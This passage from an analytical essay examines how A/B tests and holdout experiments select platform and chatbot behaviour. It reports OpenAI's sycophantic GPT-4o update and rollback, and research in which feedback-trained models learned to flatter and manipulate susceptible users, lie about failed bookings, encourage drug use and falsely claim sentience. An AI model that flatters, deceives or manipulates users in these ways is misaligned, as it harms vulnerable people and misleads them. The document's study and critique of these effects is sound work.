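Some of the delay also came from real uncertainty about the evidence. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and outside experiments have found small or mixed effects. A regulator who had read Haugen's documents in 2019 would still have had to decide what to require instead. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024, some of which treated chronological feeds as the better alternative. Such feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiment, so acting quickly on partial evidence might have made some things worse.

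Secrecy also prolonged the uncertainty. Facebook could have tested in weeks whether autoplay contributes to use that people regret, and publishing the answer in 2019 would have given courts and legislators better evidence in 2026.

The pace of testing may matter more for small launches than it did in these cases. An outside body could examine MSI as a single change, but no regulator could review 25,000 experiments a year. In the earlier example, a survey would find no effect from any one of them. Overseeing small launches requires measuring many of them together.

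### Year-long holdouts as a remedy

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to run continuous holdout experiments of at least 12 months. Each year, the platform would start a new holdout group and publish aggregate results, including how many people were still daily users after 1, 6 and 12 months, what users said in surveys or interviews, and effects on outcomes such as well-being or conflict. The platform would not have to reveal the individual changes, which it may want to keep from competitors.

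An independent auditor would check the experiment every year, because a company could make its launches look good by neglecting the old version. For example, if it stopped retraining the holdout group's ranking model, those users would get worse recommendations and the new version would look better by comparison. The report also suggests oversampling minors and extremely heavy users, since an average can hide harm to a small group.

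If this rule had applied from January 2018, Facebook would have had to publish its first results in early 2019, more than two years before Haugen's documents came out. The results would not have identified MSI as the cause, but they could have shown the public that ratings fell while daily users rose.

Such a holdout could also detect the slow drift that individual tests miss. The report suggests that if a platform's metrics typically move by a few percentage points a year, the holdout should be large enough to detect a one-point effect. For a survey result near 50%, the earlier formula for a small holdout gives 8 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 20,000 answers, which would require about 1.5 million users if 1.3% of people responded. In the invented example, 60 launches a year lower the share of satisfied users by slightly more than one point, so the survey would probably detect the decline in its first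 year.

Under the proposal, platforms would define some of the measures themselves and could choose flattering ones. Its holdouts, like any others, would understate changes in what people post. They would also miss effects that take three years to appear, because the groups start again each year. A platform could fix that by keeping a small part of each group on the old version for longer, at greater cost.

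#### Who goes without protection

A holdout test can keep safety features from people in the holdout group, as TikTok's did. Moehring and colleagues wrote an exception for such cases more than a year before TikTok's test became public. Under it, a platform may give the holdout group any change specifically meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as one that reduces suicidal thoughts, provided the change does not increase engagement or revenue.

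TikTok's protection seems to be the kind of change they had in mind, but the exception would not have forced the company to give it to everyone, because it permits such changes without requiring them. The condition about engagement could also delay the protection. If breaking up long runs of sad videos made people enjoy TikTok more and use it more, the protection would no longer qualify, and the holdout group would have to go without it for a year. A better rule would require platforms to extend a protection to everyone once they have good reason to think it prevents serious harm, regardless of its effect on engagement.

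Platforms would still need to find out whether a protection works, since some fail and a few may do harm. A platform could introduce one to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, with minors and people at known risk receiving it first. If half of users open the app on a given day, two groups of 4 million could detect a 0.2% fall in daily users within the test period, and comparing how many harmful videos each group saw might take only days. A board outside the product team could end the comparison early if the unprotected group was clearly worse off, as monitoring boards do in drug trials.

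Short staggered introductions would miss some long-run effects, such as any gradual loss of users from a safer feed. TikTok wanted to know the effect on daily users, and a year-long test would measure it better than one lasting a few weeks. But a company can learn how a protection affects retention from a less exact estimate, and keeping millions of people unprotected for a year mainly makes that estimate more precise.

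## Selection by user response in AI chat products

In a chat product such as ChatGPT, a large language model writes a new reply to each message instead of ranking existing posts. OpenAI changes ChatGPT mainly by training the model further, and it tests new versions on random groups of users before launch. The outer loop is therefore much like Facebook's or YouTube's, except that each variant changes how the model talks to people.

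OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. Engineers fine-tune a text-prediction model on good example answers. The model then answers many prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight. Unlike Facebook's weights, which were used to choose among posts people had already written, these weights affect what the model writes to everyone.

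### How a flattering model passed its tests

By early 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

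For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on offline evaluations of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

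Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results because of testers' subjective impressions, and it decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT's replies were absurdly flattering. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and received a reply that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. To reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

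### Two accounts of the decision

OpenAI and the Times agree that the measured results outweighed the testers' doubts, and they explain the flattery in similar ways. OpenAI believes that the new thumbs-up signal and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). According to the Times, the teams that examined HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

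The accounts differ on what the A/B test measured. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the metrics it looks at in such tests, but in explaining this launch it says only that the test users seemed to like the model. The claim about daily returns comes from the four employees. If they are right, HH won on retention, which companies often consider a safer goal than clicks or time spent.

The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling a specific warning, but neither account includes the messages that would show how specific the concerns were.

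Nobody seems to have designed the flattery. The Model Spec discouraged it, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation that could detect it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but GPT-4o was popular with users. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

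The episode is weaker evidence of attention capture. HH raised use, if the employees are right, but it also raised approval, at least of single replies. No one reports asking the test users a week later how they felt about their conversations. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recently studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappy people used ChatGPT more.

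A small A/B test would also miss rare harms. In a sample of conversations from after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. By the usual sample-size rule, a test would need about 2.3 million users per group to detect a 10% increase in that rate, or roughly 23,000 to detect a doubling. OpenAI would also have had to look for these signs, which it was not yet doing in April.

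### What OpenAI has said about its criteria since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account on May 2, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations and, in some cases, an opt-in test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

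OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. According to the employees, HH had beaten its rivals on that kind of measure. People may also return to an assistant because it flatters them.

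The same month, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating, and some users found it cold and asked for GPT-4o back. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, chief executive Sam Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to his message, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that in December Altman told staff to delay other projects, such as autonomous agents and advertising, for a "surge" to improve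 ChatGPT.

OpenAI could pursue its company-wide 5% target and still block a bad update, because the target is not a launch criterion. But the target gives teams a reason to propose changes that bring people back, and it makes those changes harder to block. The best evidence that the promise works would be a list of updates that OpenAI held back despite good A/B results, and its 2025 statements include no such list.

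OpenAI keeps correcting the model's manner. In 2026 it was reducing what TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* calls "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, presumably lines that hint at more if the user asks. If A/B tests had rewarded such lines because they lengthen conversations, this would be a second case of the same kind, but the lines could also have come from the training data.

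### How much pressure a launch test exerts

A company that launches a model update only if retention rises is running a simple evolutionary algorithm, with updates as the mutations and the retention test as the selection. Variation is plentiful because a change made for one purpose often alters the model's behavior elsewhere. Greater competence raises retention but is hard to achieve. A model can also keep people by agreeing with their mistakes, guessing when it should admit ignorance, ending a complete answer with another question, or letting a lonely person treat it as a friend. These behaviors can spread without anyone wanting them, as long as they come with updates that pass the test.

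However, the test alone exerts only weak pressure. A yes-or-no decision gives the company at most one bit of information about an update. Choosing the best of five versions gives at most 2.3 bits, so five such updates a year would give fewer than 12 bits. With so little information, a company could hardly teach a model a complicated strategy for holding people's attention.

Training on user feedback supplies far more information than an A/B test. If users make a million choices a day between pairs of replies, the company collects up to a million bits, and training adjusts the model directly to fit those choices. So the training probably produced most of the flattery in the HH episode. The A/B test might have removed it but favored it instead, because the ratings and usage came from people who also liked agreeable answers. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its ranking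 partly by the same points that the ranking maximized.

Even a few bits of selection can do damage if the variants differ a lot from one another. In the launch formula, the average side effect is ρ · h · i · σ_u, and σ_u is probably larger for a retrained chat model than for a change to one ranking weight, since retraining can affect the tone of every reply. A chat product may therefore drift as far in five launches as a feed does in a hundred. But reviewers also have a better chance of noticing fewer, larger changes, as Model Behavior did.

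### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a company trains a chat model directly on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round they collected conversations, picked those with the best and worst ratings, trained the model toward the best and away from the worst, and repeated the process with the new model.

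In some conversations, users described a problem, such as a temptation to return to drugs, and rated the model well if it encouraged them. Other users were undecided about something risky, asked for help with a booking that the model's software could not complete, or asked about politics. The starting model almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, playing down risks, claiming to have made bookings that had failed, and agreeing with extreme political views.

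The researchers then made only some of the users in the drug-and-temptation conversations susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. With as few as 2% susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible users from a summary of earlier conversations. In one matched pair, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model urged the user whose history suggested independence to look for the causes of his anger, but told the user whose history suggested gullibility that his staff and family were weak.

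An A/B test would favor a model that manipulates only susceptible users. Suppose 50% of ratings are thumbs-up, and manipulation raises the share to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The average rises from 50% to 50.8%, a large gain for a mature product. One reason to take this seriously is that OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

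Attempts to prevent this behavior worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this reduced the harmful behavior only a little. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk people out of booking instead. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores.

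All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not realistic in every setting. The summaries in the 2% test also made the susceptible users easy to recognize. When half of the users were susceptible, the model could learn from subtler cues, though it sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart. A real company would combine user ratings with other signals, as OpenAI does. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does.

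Later work has looked at milder feedback and at real conversations. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026) studies models that learn repeatedly from their own harmless output. One experiment repeatedly updates a model on feedback from simulated users who give only mild praise and accept refusals without complaint. If such feedback can also make a model misaligned, then protecting the susceptible 2% of users would not be enough.

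*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages over hundreds of conversations within a few months. On average, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. False claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. This may be because people who were already attached talked longer and about more intimate things. But if the chatbot's behavior caused even part of the difference, a company that chose variants by conversation length would tend to get chatbots that express more romantic interest and more often falsely claim to be sentient.

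### Chatbots that Chai tuned for retention

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Two years before HH, it published a method for making these characters more engaging. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on 50 million partial conversations to predict, for example, whether the user would send another message. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message. The reward model ranked them, much as a recommender system might rank 500 posts, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

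Chai tested three versions of the reward model on live users of its app, comparing each with the same chatbot without a reward model. It followed new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
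| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, although each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Chai normally gave a new reward model a thirty-day test only if it first beat the previous best on conversation length, in a test that usually lasted twelve hours. The version that raised retention by 24.7% had lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, so it would probably have failed the first test. Chai would then have discarded a better product by its own standard, because conversation length was a poor substitute for retention.

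Chai's researchers treat long conversations and return visits as signs that people enjoy the app, and they may often be right. Users who answered the app's rating prompts gave 84% of replies the top score of four stars. Training on those ratings lengthened conversations by at most 9.8%, much less than training on behavior did. But the ratings concern single replies, and the researchers didn't ask whether people were glad of the time they spent, so the 30.3% gain could reflect a better product or a more absorbing one. The company tested its own app, and the preprint still has placeholders for some numbers.

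A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), notes that retention may not match the metrics of true interest. It adds a second metric, average time spent per visiting user, which is no better a measure of whether users think their time was well spent.

By 2026 some researchers were using similar methods with other goals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a chat model on a combination of user behaviors, including signs of therapeutic progress, so that the training does not reward retention alone. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the live test. According to the paper's ethics statement, the same method would also work for an unconstrained engagement goal, which leaves the choice of goal to the company.

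### Variants written by agents

In *A/B Test Bandwidth*, Schultzberg writes that artificial intelligence now helps staff at Spotify and elsewhere write code and suggest ideas so fast that testing has become the bottleneck. Schultzberg quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta already has more good ideas than computing power or groups of people to test them with. Spotify has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells its testing software to other companies, but OpenAI's $1.1 billion purchase of Statsig, which makes such software, is consistent with it.

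A shortage of test users limits how fast a product can change, no matter what writes the variants. It also means that much of the selection happens before live testing, because only the candidates that score best offline reach users. In the YouTube system that Wang and colleagues built, one agent runs every five minutes, proposing changes and scoring them on past data. Another agent ranks the results once a day and decides which changes to try on live users and which tests to end. If a company picks the top 1% of its candidates instead of the top 10%, the launch formula predicts side effects about 50% larger per launch.

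One part of this system searches user logs for patterns, such as whether shared videos also get more viewing time, and uses them to build new rewards. Wang and colleagues describe the overall goal as long-term user satisfaction, but this part's stated objective is to find signals that predict engagement. It scores new rewards on measures such as how well the model predicts long viewing. The final decision uses YouTube's business metrics, which the paper does not name.

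The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. On the metric for YouTube as a whole, the average improvement it found was larger than those from 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand over a similar period. The rewritten reward raised that metric by only 0.05%. As in the earlier example of 1,000 variants, a survey could not detect a side effect that small from any one launch.

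Other companies have built similar systems. Meta's *MLE Agents* (2026) improved a search ranker and raised the number of searches by 0.23% in a large A/B test, partly with designs the team had never tried. *A/B Agent* (2026) tests each round of new recommendation strategies on 10% of live traffic, against a control group of the same size. Zhang and colleagues observe that as a recommender system matures, expected gains shrink while the number of plausible ideas grows, which is when variants that take little effort to produce are most useful.

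Engineers still make some decisions themselves. At Meta, for example, they choose the objective and review the final models. In *AgentX*, a language model may make mistakes of judgment, but conventional code must produce every fact in the record, because models can invent metrics or write subtly wrong programs. These rules protect the accuracy of the results but add no measure of what users think, so they would not catch a change that raises the metric for a bad reason.

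All of these systems change feeds and search rankings. If a chat company adopted the same approach, agents would propose new reward weights or standing instructions, and the number of versions the company could try would no longer depend on how many its engineers could write.

### Where the analogy holds

| | Recommender systems | Chat products |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variants | Engineers and, increasingly, agents make many small changes | Engineers train several versions of a model, each combining many changes |
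| Launch criterion | Usually use or revenue, with guardrails and human review | At OpenAI, offline evaluations, testers' impressions, user ratings and usage |
| Cycle length | Days or weeks per test, with many tests at once | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, but new instructions within hours |
| Reversibility | Easy to switch back, though followed accounts and creators' habits remain | About a day for GPT-4o, though some users resist losing a version they like |
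| Visibility to outsiders | Low, because every feed is different | High for a change in tone, low for what happens in private conversations |
| Feedback used in training | Clicks, viewing and other actions, automatically | Ratings and choices between replies, with weights that the company sets |

The rollback is the best argument against treating ChatGPT as another Facebook. OpenAI began to withdraw HH three days after its full release, while outsiders needed 44 months to learn how Facebook's 2018 ranking worked. Users could see and quote the flattery, and because the change reached everyone at once, thousands of people could compare examples. Users of a feed that drifts toward angrier posts have no such shared evidence. OpenAI also had a working earlier version to return to.

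The overruled warning fits the analogy much better. People whose job was to judge the model's behavior disliked it, but OpenAI overruled them because the measured user response was good. Facebook staff who raised doubts about the weight on emoji reactions in 2017 were also overruled, as was a TikTok manager who objected to the placebo reset. OpenAI later promised to let such judgments block a launch, a power Facebook's safety researchers did not have in 2020.

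The rollback also left some sycophancy in place. Users had forced out a version that changed abruptly, but OpenAI replaced it with a milder, still sycophantic version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before it, although the company publicly described it as more balanced. GPT-4o stayed the default until August.

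Users' attachment to a model may make later reversals harder. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a small group of users was begging Altman to keep GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had taken the demand for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The old model may have been better for these users, or they may have become dependent on it. A company that decides by usage, as Altman said he would, can't tell which is true.

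Harm in private conversations can also go unnoticed. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died.
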